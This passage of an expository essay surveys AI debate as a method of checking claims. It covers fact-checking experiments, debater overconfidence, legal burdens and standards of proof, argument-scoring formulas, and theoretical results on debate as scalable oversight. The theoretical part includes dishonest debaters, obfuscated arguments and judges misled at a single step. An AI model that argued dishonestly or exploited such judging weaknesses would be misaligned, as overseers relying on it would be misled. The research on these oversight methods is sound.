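Debate clearly beat the single model, but it beat cooperation by only three claims in 500 with the fact-checkers' evidence and two in 500 with the search. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from models discussing the evidence, and very little from their opposing each other. A debate also cost over three times as much as a single check, though less than the vote. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) argues that such methods should always be compared with one that has the same budget and no separate roles.

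He and colleagues next trained a small open model as moderator, using debates about 3,068 other claims with known verdicts. Given the fact-checkers' evidence, the model scored 83.4 per cent, compared with 80.4 per cent for the same model trained to check claims alone. Given evidence from a search, the figures were 72.0 and 70.2 per cent.

The trained moderator also scored 65.0 per cent when no participant in the debate had any evidence. A moderator that judged only whether the claim was supported should usually have answered "not enough evidence". This one was matching the fact-checkers' verdicts using what the models had learned in training or the type of claim. High accuracy in this experiment is evidence that the system can tell true claims from false ones, but much weaker evidence that it can tell when reasons support a claim.

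Claims with too little evidence are an awkward case for this design, because neither debater argues that the evidence is insufficient. One such claim was that Daniel Andrews, then premier of the Australian state of Victoria, had sold water rights to China. The single model labeled it refuted. In the debate, both sides speculated, and the moderator correctly concluded that there wasn't enough evidence.

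Without training, however, moderators gave neutral verdicts too readily. The small model wrongly answered "conflicting evidence" at a rate of 26.2 per cent, about twice its rate when working alone, and "not enough evidence" at a rate of 9.4 per cent. Hearing two opposed arguments may have made easy cases look balanced. Training cut these rates to 1.5 and 2.0 per cent. To judge whether training succeeded, we would also need to know how often the trained moderator recognised a claim that really lacked evidence, because a moderator that never gave a neutral verdict would score zero on both error rates.

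### Does opposition make debaters more modest?

We might hope a debater becomes less sure of its case after hearing a good objection. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tested whether this happens with ten models in 60 debates about public policy. In each debate, the two sides simultaneously wrote an opening, then a rebuttal, then a closing speech. After every speech, each debater privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own chance of winning.

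Only one side can win, so the two bets should add up to about 100. The average bet was 72.9 after the opening, 77.7 after the rebuttal and 83.3 after the closing speech. In 61.7 per cent of the debates, both sides' final bets were 75 or more. When models debated copies of themselves and were told that their opponent was equally capable, their bets still rose from 64.1 to 75.2. Even when models were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50 per cent, their bets rose from 50.0 to 57.1. The best remedy was to ask debaters to think about why their opponent might win, which limited the rise to about 3 points.

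A debater could think its case is weak and still bet on winning because it expects the judge to accept the case, so the bet doesn't measure how well the debater thinks its reasons support its claim. The models tested are also older. Still, the result is evidence against the hope that debaters will notice when they are losing an argument. Competition may not fully explain the overconfidence, because models also become overconfident in discussions that nobody wins. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), one small model reported 98 per cent confidence on hard arithmetic problems after a discussion, but only 14 per cent of its answers were correct.

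In a different setting, criticism does lead some models to claim less. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to revise paragraphs from published papers to withstand peer review. GPT-6 Astra retracted 7.9 per cent of the original claims, and 25.3 per cent when it first wrote a critical review of the paragraph and then revised to address it. Claude Opus 5.5 retracted only 1.2 per cent after the same procedure.

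Many of GPT-6 Astra's retreats from claims were improvements. Two PhD students read the full papers and agreed that it had changed 48 of the 58 claims they checked. They agreed that 28 of the changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. The 28 included every change to a claim that both students considered overstated or contradicted. The added caveats were worse. The students examined 60 of them, from three models, and agreed that 36 were redundant.

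In Liao and colleagues' experiment, the models were editing somebody else's paragraph and lost nothing by weakening it. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters had a side to defend, and the judging rules treated a change of argument as damaging to credibility.

### Making it worthwhile to retreat

Suppose the tutoring proposer thinks its original claim has a chance $w$ of winning. It could retreat to a narrower claim, which the judge would accept with probability $q$, for a reward of $r$, where a full win is worth 1 and a loss 0. Retreating pays only if

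$$rq > w.$$

In an ordinary debate, abandoning the original claim counts as losing, so the reward $r$ for retreating is 0 and the proposer should keep defending "adopt it everywhere" as long as it has any chance of winning. Suppose $q$ is 0.9. If the proposer realises that $w$ is only 0.2, a reward of 0.25 is enough to make it retreat. If it is overconfident and puts $w$ at 0.83, like the average debater at the end of Prasad and Nguyen's debates, the reward would have to exceed 0.92.

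If the reward were 1, the proposer would do best by claiming almost nothing from the start, so the reward has to shrink as the claim becomes less informative.

Most existing rules leave a debater little room to revise its claim. In the formal dialogues of *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), a speaker may withdraw a supporting statement, but withdrawing the initial claim ends the dialogue, and conceding the opponent's initial claim loses it. Such rules make sense because a proposer that could change its claim freely could evade every objection, as Alice tried to do by switching from Alaska to Hawaii.

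A compromise would be to let the proposer narrow its claim but not replace it. It could go from "adopt it everywhere" to "adopt it at schools like these 12", but not to "reduce class sizes". The critic could reply to the narrower claim, the judge would rule on it, and the record would show that the original had failed. The critic would also need a reason to concede, or it would attack the narrower claim just as hard. Elasky and colleagues take a step toward this by allowing the critic to agree with the proposer.

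Another option is to reward models for well-calibrated confidence. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) trains models to attach a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer, and rewards both accuracy and confidence that matches it. This training would encourage a proposer to use words like "probably" when its confidence is low. But it needs questions with known answers, and it matches confidence to whether an answer is correct, which can differ from whether the stated reasons support it. It also doesn't address claims that are too broad or that overstate causation.

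These rules depend on a judge who can tell a useful qualification from an empty one. Liao and colleagues had two models review the revised paragraphs, then review them again with only the added qualifications deleted. The overall score fell by 0.82 points on a ten-point scale, even though most of the qualifications the students checked were redundant. Part of the drop may reflect other content lost in the cuts. But if the models were rewarding the qualifications themselves, a proposer trained against such judges would learn to add caveats everywhere, and the district would get a recommendation too hedged to criticize or act on.

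## How much support a claim needs, and who must supply it

The official in the tutoring debate ruled that the proposer's reasons did not support expansion, because nobody had figures for the other schools. Another official could have read the same exchange and ruled the other way, because the critic never showed that scores rose elsewhere. Even if the two officials agreed on every fact, they would disagree about who loses when evidence is missing, and perhaps about how much evidence is enough. Courts have to settle both questions in every case, so most of the theory about them comes from law.

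### Who loses when the judge is unsure

A party with the burden of production has to offer some evidence on a point before the judge will consider that point. A party with the burden of persuasion loses if the judge is still unsure at the end. The standard of proof is how convincing that party's case has to be.

In *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, Calegari and Sartor (2020) give the example of a woman who shot and killed a robber in her house. She has the burden of production for self-defence, so the court ignores that possibility unless she offers some evidence of it. Once she does, the prosecution must persuade the court that she did not act in self-defence. If it remains unclear whether the robber was threatening her or running away, the court acquits her. Their other example is a doctor who has harmed a patient and can escape liability only by showing that she was not negligent.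 If it remains unclear whether she followed the medical guidelines, the court holds her liable. The outcomes differ because the burden of persuasion is on the prosecution in the first case and on the doctor in the second.

Their formal model first marks each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided, without taking the burdens into account. Everything in dispute in these two cases is undecided at that stage, and only applying the burden of persuasion produces a verdict. An argument that has to meet this burden also fails if one of its earlier steps is in doubt, so the prosecution can't meet its burden with a witness who may be unreliable.

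Lawyers also speak of a tactical burden of proof, which is easy to confuse with these. Gordon and Walton, in *A Formal Model of Legal Proofs Standard and Burdens*, define it as an advocate's estimate of whether their side would lose if the argument stopped now. It moves back and forth between the sides as the case goes on. When the critic pointed out that an easier test could explain the rise in scores, the proposer, who had the burden of persuasion throughout, also acquired a tactical burden to reply.

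A judge in court can't avoid these rules, because judges must deliver a judgment and may not answer that the matter is unclear (Linna and Linna, 2025, *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*). Linna and Linna warn that an AI system that decided cases on weak evidence, without applying the burden of proof, would bypass a basic part of a fair procedure. A school district has more freedom, because it can wait for better figures. But the programme stays at 12 schools while the district waits, which in effect puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to expand it.

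### Four standards of proof

Gordon and Walton define four legal standards precisely enough for a computer to apply. The audience, such as a judge or jury, gives each argument a weight between 0 and 1. An argument counts only if the audience accepts its premises and no exception to it holds. Let $w^+$ be the weight of the strongest argument for the claim and $w^-$ the weight of the strongest argument against it.

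| Standard | What the claim needs |
|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | At least one argument for it that counts |
| Preponderance of the evidence | $w^+ > w^-$ |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Preponderance, and also $w^+ > \alpha$ and $w^+ - w^- > \beta$ |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Clear and convincing evidence, and also $w^- < \gamma$ |

Preponderance, the usual standard in civil cases, only compares the weights on each side. A claim meets it with a weight of 0.2 against 0.1, even though both sides are weak. The higher standards add absolute requirements. For example, if $\gamma$ is 0.3, a claim with a weight of 0.95 in its favour still doesn't meet the "beyond reasonable doubt" standard when there is an objection with a weight of 0.5.

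Gordon and Walton leave the values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the rules of each setting. They also reject reading the standards as probabilities, such as 0.51 for preponderance. People argue about facts largely because they lack the statistics that would give them a probability, and arguments are rarely independent. Two witnesses who agree are normally more convincing than one, but not if they come from a group whose members tend to back up each other's lies. The model therefore compares only the strongest argument on each side. This avoids counting the same point twice, but it also means that five independent studies of equal weight count for no more than one, unless the audience combines them into a single argument.

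### Who has to answer a critical question

Gordon and Walton build on an earlier model called Carneades. In *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007) ask what happens when somebody raises a critical question about an argument. On one theory, the argument fails until its proponent answers, while on another, the question has no effect until the questioner supports it with evidence.

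Gordon and colleagues think that each theory is right for some questions, so Carneades has three kinds of premise. The proponent must support an ordinary premise from the start. An assumption holds until somebody questions it, and then the proponent must support it. An exception defeats the argument only if the other side produces evidence for it. In an argument from expert opinion, the ordinary premise is that the person is an expert, the assumption is that the opinion rests on evidence, and the exception is that the expert is unreliable. Unreliability is an exception because it is easier to produce one instance of it than to prove that there have been none. In general, Gordon and colleagues give the burden of production to the side with better access to the evidence.

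In the tutoring argument, the 8-point rise is an ordinary premise. The claim that scores did not rise elsewhere is best treated as an assumption, which the proposer has to support once the critic asks. The possibility that a tutor leaked the test to pupils is an exception, and the critic should have to offer some sign that it happened.

If a debate protocol treated every question as an exception, which the critic must support with evidence, the proposer would win whenever the critic had no data, even if the critic had found a serious gap. If it treated every question as an assumption, which the proposer must defend, the critic could win by asking more questions than the proposer could answer. Access to evidence is less help in choosing who should bear the burden when the debaters are two copies of one model reading the same documents. In that case, it seems fairest to make the proposer support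 anything its claim depends on, since it could have claimed less.

Carneades also lets the standard change during a case. Gordon and colleagues work through a murder trial in which a defence witness says that the victim attacked the defendant with a knife. Under the scintilla standard, this meets the burden of production for self-defence. A prosecution witness then says that the defendant had time to run away. If the two testimonies are equally strong, self-defence stands, because the prosecution has the burden of persuasion in a criminal trial. In a civil case over the same killing, the defence would have that burden, so the self-defence claim would fail. Gordon and colleagues mention O.J. Simpson, who was acquitted of murder but lost the later civil case.

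Even within a single argument, some premises may need more support than others. Governatori and Maher (2017), in *Annotated Defeasible Logic*, attach a separate standard to each premise of a rule. The district might accept a rough estimate of how many tutors it could hire but require strong evidence that tutoring caused the rise, because the programme would be pointless otherwise.

### Winning a debate and meeting a standard

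A verdict between two rival answers only ranks them, but a standard of proof is absolute, so a claim can fail it even when no rival does better.

Suppose the district thinks that expanding the programme wrongly would be 9 times as costly as wrongly leaving it alone. Let $p$ be the probability, given the reasons in the debate, that expansion is the right course. Accepting the recommendation has an expected cost of $9(1-p)$ and rejecting it has an expected cost of $p$, so the district should accept only if

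$$9(1-p) < p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{9}{9+1} = 0.9.$$

Suppose the judge of a debate gives a probability of 0.6 that expansion is the right choice and 0.4 that leaving things alone is. Expansion wins the debate but falls well short of the standard for adopting it, because adopting it would have an expected loss of 3.6, compared with 0.6 for rejecting it.

The calculation is useful even though Gordon and Walton would object to using a probability here and the official is unlikely to have an exact one. People can often say how much worse one mistake would be than the other, even when they can't say what "convincing" means. If the district could cancel the programme after a term, for example, a wrong expansion would do less harm and a lower standard would be enough.

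If accepting a false claim is as bad as rejecting a true one, the threshold for accepting a claim is a probability of 0.5. When exactly one of two answers is right, the better-supported answer always meets that threshold. Most debate experiments use this setup, so they don't test what happens when one error is much worse than the other, or when both answers are bad.

The format of a debate determines whether the judge can say that neither side has made its case:

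| Format | What can happen when both cases are weak |
|---|---|
| The judge picks one of two rival answers | The less weak answer wins |
| The judge gives each rival answer a probability | The judge can stay near 50-50, but somebody must still decide what probability is enough |
| The judge rules on one proposal, which a critic attacks | The proposal fails, if the proposer has the burden of persuasion |
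| The judge may also answer "not enough evidence" | The claim stays open |

Letting an adjudicator declare a debate unresolved doesn't guarantee that the winning case meets an absolute standard of support. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026), the adjudicator declares a dispute unresolved unless one side's score leads by a set margin. This prevents narrow wins, but a poor case can still win if the opposing case is sufficiently worse.

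A rule for combining verdicts can also determine who bears the burden of proof without anybody noticing. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes a panel of three models that check whether evidence supports a claim. One of them, the skeptic, looks for contradictions and gaps and has a veto. However, the software that combines their verdicts checks for a majority before it considers the veto, so the skeptic can't stop a claim that the other two accept. Reversing that order would make the panel much stricter without changing any model's verdict.

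In any debate format, a claim that has not been established may still be true. Governatori and Maher imagine a legal system that compensates people who were wrongly accused. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it proves neither guilt nor innocence, so the defendant goes free without compensation. Similarly, nobody should cite the tutoring verdict as evidence that tutoring doesn't work.

### When nobody states the standard

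Suppose the proposer finds the missing figures, and scores at the other schools stayed flat. The critic can reply that the 12 schools volunteered, and that only a trial with randomly chosen schools would settle the matter. If the proposer finds such a trial, the critic can ask whether the gains lasted. Each request is fair under some standard, so an official who has not decided how much evidence is enough will struggle to tell when the critic asks for too much. The critic can therefore win by raising the standard each time the proposer meets it. A proposer can do the opposite and argue that some evidence is better than none, which amounts to the scintilla standard.

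The obvious remedy is to set the standard before the debate and tell both sides what it is. The critic then has to argue that the case falls short of that standard, and the judge can ask what evidence would meet it.

Judges given the same instructions may still apply very different standards. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* gave four open models the same evidence on 300 claims, of which fact-checkers had found 105 supported and 105 refuted. For the other 90, the evidence was insufficient or conflicting. A small Qwen model judged 203 claims to be either supported or refuted and was right on 75 per cent of those, while a Qwen model three times its size did so for 146 and was right on 81 per cent. The larger model gave the correct verdict on 30 fewer claims overall because it so often answered that there wasn't enough information.

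Which of the two is the better judge depends on how harmful a wrong verdict would be, which the instructions didn't specify. A model can also be cautious without being accurate. A third model, Nemotron, decided only 79 claims and was right on just 72 per cent of them. These were fairly small models with their reasoning switched off, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how current systems would perform.

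The same study then removed the fact-checkers' evidence and left only passages written for other claims. The systems tested this way still reached a verdict on 7 to 14 per cent of claims. The models may have learned some of the answers in training, as in the debates that He and colleagues ran without evidence, but nearly all of these verdicts were wrong about whether the evidence given to the judge supported the claim.

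One of those systems enforces the burden of production in software. Two models look for quotations that support or contradict the claim, and a third, the auditor, reads each quotation without knowing which side it was meant to help. The software accepts a finding only if the auditor's reading agrees, and if it accepts none, the system abstains. With the small Qwen model in every role, the system decided 166 claims and was right on 78 per cent of them, slightly better than the same model judging alone. In an earlier trial, the system corrected three of the single judge's verdicts, but its reasoning was unsound in two of those cases.

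### What surviving a challenge is worth

A claim that has survived a critic's attack deserves more confidence than one that nobody has challenged. How much more depends on the critic. Let $s$ be the proportion of claims that are supported, $d$ the proportion of unsupported claims that the critic flags, and $f$ the proportion of supported claims that it flags by mistake. By Bayes' rule,

$$\Pr(\text{supported} \mid \text{not flagged}) = \frac{s(1-f)}{s(1-f) + (1-s)(1-d)}.$$

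Suppose 70 of 100 claims are supported, and a good critic flags 80 per cent of the unsupported claims and 10 per cent of the supported ones. That leaves 63 supported claims and 6 unsupported ones, so an unflagged claim has about a 91 per cent chance of being supported. A weak critic that flags only 20 per cent of the unsupported claims, with the same rate of false alarms, leaves 63 supported and 24 unsupported. An unflagged claim then has about a 72 per cent chance of being supported, hardly better than the original 70 per cent.

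If accepting an unsupported claim is 9 times as bad as rejecting a supported one, the judge should accept claims that the good critic doesn't object to, but not those that only the weak critic has checked. To raise the probability that a claim is supported from 70 to 90 per cent with this rate of false alarms, a critic has to catch about 77 per cent of unsupported claims. A judge who doesn't know the critic's catch rate can't tell how strongly a lack of objection supports a claim. To learn that rate, someone has to test the critic on claims already known to be supported or unsupported.

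The weak critic's objections are also unreliable. It flags 7 supported claims and 6 unsupported ones, so a flagged claim is still slightly more likely than not to be supported. If the rules require a critic to object to every claim, a claim survives only when the judge overrules the objection. In that case $d$ and $f$ describe the critic and judge together, and a critic that persuades judges to reject supported claims raises $f$.

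Adding more critics helps only if they catch problems the first one misses. If a second critic were as good as the first and made its mistakes independently, a claim that survived both would have about a 98 per cent chance of being supported. If the second critic misses exactly what the first one misses, the figure stays at 91 per cent. Models often share mistakes. In an earlier trial with 100 claims, the fact-checking system described above used the same model as the single judge and reached 50 verdicts. It got 22 wrong, and the single judge was also wrong on all 22 of those claims. In the main experiment, using an auditor from a different model family did not make the system's errors more independent of the judge's.

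### From arguments to a number

A judge weighing several arguments could combine them with a fixed formula. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) have a model write arguments for and against a claim, and sometimes further arguments for and against those. The model rates each argument between 0 and 1, and a formula called DF-QuAD uses these ratings to calculate how strong the claim is.

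DF-QuAD first combines all the supporting arguments into one number, $v_s$, and all the attacking arguments into another, $v_a$. If the arguments on one side have strengths $v_1, \dots, v_n$, their combined strength is

$$1 - (1-v_1)(1-v_2)\cdots(1-v_n),$$

or 0 if there are none. The claim starts with a base score $v_0$, and its final strength is

$$\sigma = \begin{cases} v_0 + (1-v_0)(v_s - v_a) & \text{if } v_s \ge v_a,\\ v_0 - v_0(v_a - v_s) & \text{if } v_a > v_s. \end{cases}$$

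Suppose the tutoring claim starts at 0.5. The proposer's argument that scores had been flat for years has a strength of 0.8, and the objection that the test may have been easier has a strength of 0.6. The claim ends up at $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. If the critic adds an objection that the marking may have been more generous, also with a strength of 0.6, the two objections have a combined strength of $1 - 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.84$, and the claim falls to $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.04 = 0.48$.

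Freedman and colleagues call a claim true if its strength is above 0.5, so the second objection reverses the verdict. But it nearly repeats the first, and a critic could reverse many verdicts by rewording one good point. The second objection would not affect the verdict under Gordon and Walton's rule, which compares only the strongest arguments.

Freedman and colleagues chose the 0.5 threshold because it suited the task and was easy to test, and they didn't tune it. *MArgE* (2025), a later system that combines arguments from several models, uses the same threshold. For a claim with a base score of 0.5, this threshold is the preponderance standard, since the claim's strength exceeds 0.5 exactly when its supporters outweigh its attackers. For example, a supporter at 0.2 and an attacker at 0.1 give the claim a strength of 0.55, so the system calls it true.

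The base score also matters a good deal. On 500 medical claims, GPT-4o was right 85 per cent of the time when asked directly, and 83 per cent of the time with one argument on each side and its own estimate as the base score. With a base score of 0.5, so that only the arguments counted, accuracy fell to 74 per cent. Much of the system's accuracy therefore came from the model's initial opinion of the claim, which does not show whether the written arguments support it.

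The main advantage of such a graph is that a user can see which argument decided the verdict and correct its rating. In one example, the system wrongly rejected a claim because it had rated an attacking argument at 0.9. A user who noticed the fallacy in that argument could correct the verdict by lowering the rating to 0.5. Freedman and colleagues prove that raising the rating of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's strength, and that doing so for an argument on the other side never increases it.

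However, as Stan and Napoletano (2026) point out in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, the final number measures how far one side is ahead, not the probability that the verdict is correct. The lead can be close to zero even when the verdict is correct, so an official who needs to be 90 per cent sure can't simply wait for a strength of 0.9. Agreement among models isn't a probability either. When all three models on the paper's panels agreed, they were still wrong 18 per cent of the time.

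Their alternative uses only the record of which answers each model proposed, challenged or conceded, not the arguments it gave. It weights these moves by each model's accuracy on questions with known answers, and about 25 such questions are enough. The resulting confidence differed from actual accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points on average, compared with more than 15 for nearly all the published methods they tested. The method is useful for deciding whether an answer is true, but it can't show whether a model's reasons support the answer because it doesn't use them.

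A formula can also create bad incentives. In Giovannelli and Kent's system, each debater tries to maximise the strength of its overall thesis, which by default is the average strength of its $n$ claims multiplied by $n/(n+1)$. One claim at 0.9 gives 0.45, while four claims at 0.7 give 0.56. Several moderately supported claims therefore score higher than a single well-supported one, which seems likely to encourage overclaiming. Another of their rules is more helpful because it caps each claim at the strength of the weakest premise it depends on. Once the critic has exposed a missing premise with a strength of 0.3, the claim can't score above 0.3.

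### Accepting a claim only after it passes checks

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes a protocol that, unlike these methods, limits how often a judge will accept a false claim. A person asks a model for details of its claim and checks them. Each check must have a known upper limit, $q$, on the probability that a false claim would pass it, whatever the model answers. The person starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by $1/q$ after each pass. They accept the claim when the score reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the highest risk they are willing to take of accepting a false claim.

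The person rejects the claim if it fails a single check or if they run out of time, so the model has the burden of persuasion throughout. The person may ask for clarification, but a clear and convincing explanation adds nothing to the score.

Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, meaning that it meets 10 separate requirements. The person repeatedly picks one requirement at random and checks it against the records. If any requirement is broken, the schedule passes each check with a probability of at most 0.9. With $\delta = 0.05$, the score has to reach 20, which takes 29 passes, so checking all 10 requirements would be quicker.

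The method is more useful when a quick check can expose an error anywhere in the work. To check the product of two large matrices, for instance, a person can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector and compare the results. A wrong product passes this check at most half the time, so five checks are enough to catch most wrong products. The proposal compares five checks with doing the whole multiplication by hand, assuming the same total effort and particular rates of human error. The checks would let through a wrong product at most 3.3 per cent of the time, compared with 6.2 per cent for the full multiplication.

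Every extra check also adds a chance of wrongly rejecting a true claim. If the model answers properly 99 per cent of the time and the person checks properly 99 per cent of the time, a correct schedule is guaranteed only about a 56 per cent chance of passing all 29 checks. The proposal therefore sets separate limits on how often false claims are accepted and true ones rejected, and for some tasks no number of checks meets both.

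$\delta$ limits the chance that the protocol accepts a false claim, not the chance that a claim it accepts is false. If only one claim in 20 were true, a protocol that accepted 90 per cent of true claims and 5 per cent of false ones would accept slightly more false claims than true ones.

The person couldn't use this protocol to check the whole tutoring recommendation, because nobody knows how likely a bad recommendation is to pass any particular question. They could use it to check parts of the argument, such as the claim that the reported scores match the schools' records.

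### Objections that nobody raised

All of these methods ignore objections that nobody raises. In Carneades, whether a claim is acceptable depends only on the arguments the parties put forward, and an assumption holds until somebody questions it. Gordon and colleagues compare this with Dutch civil procedure, in which a court must accept factual claims that the other party has not disputed. In an argument graph, an attack that no model generated has a strength of 0. If nobody listed room size as a requirement, the conference schedule could pass every check and still put the keynote in a room that is too small.

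If the critic in the tutoring debate had not thought of the other schools, the official would probably have accepted the recommendation. A stricter standard might not have helped, because "beyond reasonable doubt" adds to "clear and convincing evidence" a limit on how strong the best argument against the claim can be, and there would have been no argument against it.

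## Why the better-supported side is expected to win

Debate therefore works only if the critic raises the objections that matter. Irving and colleagues don't set out their argument for expecting this in numbered steps, but it needs five premises:

1. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each wants to expose the other's mistakes.
2. Any case for a false claim contains a flaw somewhere.
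3. The opponent can find that flaw.
4. The debaters can narrow their dispute to one step that the judge is able to check.
5. The judge decides that step correctly.

If all five hold, a debater who makes a false claim loses to a good opponent, and a model trained to win debates should learn to make true claims.

### Narrowing a dispute about a sum

Suppose eight schools recorded 50, 47, 61, 38, 55, 42, 49 and 60 hours of tutoring in one week. The true total is 402, but the proposer says 412. The official has time to look up only one school's record and to check that pairs of numbers add up.

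The proposer has to split the total in two, and gives 196 hours for the first four schools and 216 for the last four. The critic has added up the records and disputes the 216. The proposer splits it into 97 for the fifth and sixth schools and 119 for the seventh and eighth, and the critic disputes the 119. The proposer splits that into 49 for the seventh school and 70 for the eighth, and the critic disputes the 70. The official looks up the eighth school's record, finds 60 hours, and rules against the proposer.

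The proposer could have put the extra 10 hours somewhere else, but couldn't have removed them. As long as the parts must add up to 412, at least one part is wrong at every stage, and the critic can point to it. Each stage halves the number of schools in dispute, so even a million schools would take only 20 stages. If the proposer had started with the true total and split it correctly, the critic would have had nothing to dispute.

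Irving and colleagues apply the same method to counting the prime numbers in a huge range and to checking a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. One debater says that a particular lemma is the first mistake in the proof, the other explains how the lemma follows from earlier results, and they continue until they disagree about one small inference. The judge can see whether the conclusion follows from statements that both debaters accept, even if the judge doesn't know what the terms mean. The first debater can't move on to another supposed mistake after saying that this one was the first.

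The claim "The district should adopt the programme everywhere" doesn't split up as neatly. The official has to weigh test scores against costs and the supply of tutors, with no rule for combining them. Irving and colleagues say that narrowing works perfectly when considerations combine in a way as simple as addition, but concede that it may not work in general.

### What a limited judge can decide

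The main theoretical result about debate concerns how hard a question the judge can settle. Computer scientists usually call a procedure efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. An efficient judge working alone can solve the problems in the class P. If a single model can give the judge a solution to check, the judge can settle the problems in NP. For example, the model can show that a school timetable without clashes exists by producing one.

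It is harder for a single model to show that a move in the board game Go is the best one, because that depends on every possible reply. In a debate, the opponent chooses the reply. If $q$ is the question and $H$ is the judge's verdict, the proposer wins with perfect play when

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1.$$

In words, the proposer can choose an opening statement and then answer whatever the critic replies, turn after turn, so that the judge finally accepts. Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and probably many problems far harder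 than those in NP.

The judge sees only one path through the tree of possible arguments and replies, which may be exponentially large. Similarly, a novice who can't judge a move in Go can still count the score when the game is over. If Black has a winning strategy and follows it, Black wins whatever White does, so one finished game between perfect players shows who had the better position.

"Optimal play" therefore assumes that each debater always finds a winning statement if there is one, which can mean searching that whole tree. In the sum, the critic had to add up every record to know which half to dispute. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original framework needs an honest debater who can simulate exponentially many steps. They designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number,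 even against a dishonest debater who uses exponentially many, but these cover fewer problems.

Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies, and they hope that debaters close to optimal will also be honest, but describe this hope as "far from a solid argument". Real models will at best play well, not perfectly. Training might also fail to stabilize. Two models could learn to be honest, lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a copy that starts lying again.

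### How little the judge has to read

Human time is scarce, so it also matters how much of a debate the judge must read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to be sure of the right verdict, given perfect debaters.

Suppose the question is what a circuit outputs, where a circuit is a network of simple gates that each turn two bits into one. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate. The other, Bob, either accepts this or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, then Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit with $s$ gates, the judge reads at most

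$$\log_2 s + 3 \text{ bits}.$$

With a million gates, $\log_2 s$ is about 19.9, so the judge reads about 23 bits out of more than a million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that for any problem that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the size of the input. They show that this number can't grow much more slowly, because the judge must read at least $\log_2 n$ bits if the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the input.

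This saves the judge time, but Alice still has to write out a million values and Bob has to check them. It also requires a rule for every step. The judge can look up a gate's correct output in a table, but no such table exists for a sentence in a policy report. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a judge could read as little in a debate between real language models.

The fifth premise matters more because the judge reads so little. The verdict depends on one step, so a judge who gets that step wrong gets the verdict wrong, even if the other million steps are sound.

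### False claims without a flaw

If a total is wrong, some part of the calculation must be wrong. It is less plausible that every false everyday claim has a flaw in the reasons for it. Suppose a careful trial supported expanding a tutoring program, but the expansion failed. An honest critic might have found no flaw in the reasons for expanding it, in which case the better-supported side would have won the debate even though its claim was false.

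A forecast can also mislead without containing a false step. If the proposer predicts scores year by year for 20 years and assumes slightly good luck in each, every year looks plausible but the final result is very unlikely. Irving and colleagues note that simple narrowing fails here because the critic can't point to any single year as wrong.

In the game Irving and colleagues propose, exposing one flaw is enough to win, whereas competitive debaters usually have to answer every point their opponents make. That rule is too harsh on a case built from several pieces of weak evidence, since each piece has an obvious flaw. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that a critic can attack a weak point only if the proposer overstated it.

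### Finding a flaw by sampling

The third premise fails when neither debater can tell which step is wrong, a problem known as an obfuscated argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows that for some claims the critic does not need to know which step is wrong.

Suppose a claim is true if most of the 99 papers in a field support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of catching a false statement. Over ten such debates, each with a new random pick, he would catch at least one about 94 per cent of the time.

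If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake could overturn her case, and Bob would have to check all 50. Li and colleagues therefore let Bob win by showing that Alice's case is too sensitive to small errors. They prove that, under this rule, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, provided that the claim has a case robust to such errors. Earlier protocols for the same kind of problem guaranteed only that each dishonest strategy had some reply that would beat it, and that reply could be hard to find.

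A true claim with only a fragile case loses under this rule. That seems right if the judge is assessing support, but it could exclude many ordinary arguments. If the tutoring recommendation needs all ten of its premises to be true and one is false, picking a premise at random finds the false one only one time in ten. The odds get worse when each premise rests on further claims. If Bob has a one in four chance of picking the false claim at each level, his chance of finding the error is one in 16 after two levels and about one in 1,000 after five.

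### When both sides have true things to say

The critic may also face an opponent who says nothing false. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine a politician who wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage usually go with higher or lower productivity. Two economists, one on each side, each submit four historical examples, and the politician checks all eight. Suppose one side has 32 examples to choose from and the other has 8. Both can supply four, so the submitted examples alone don't show which side has more evidence.

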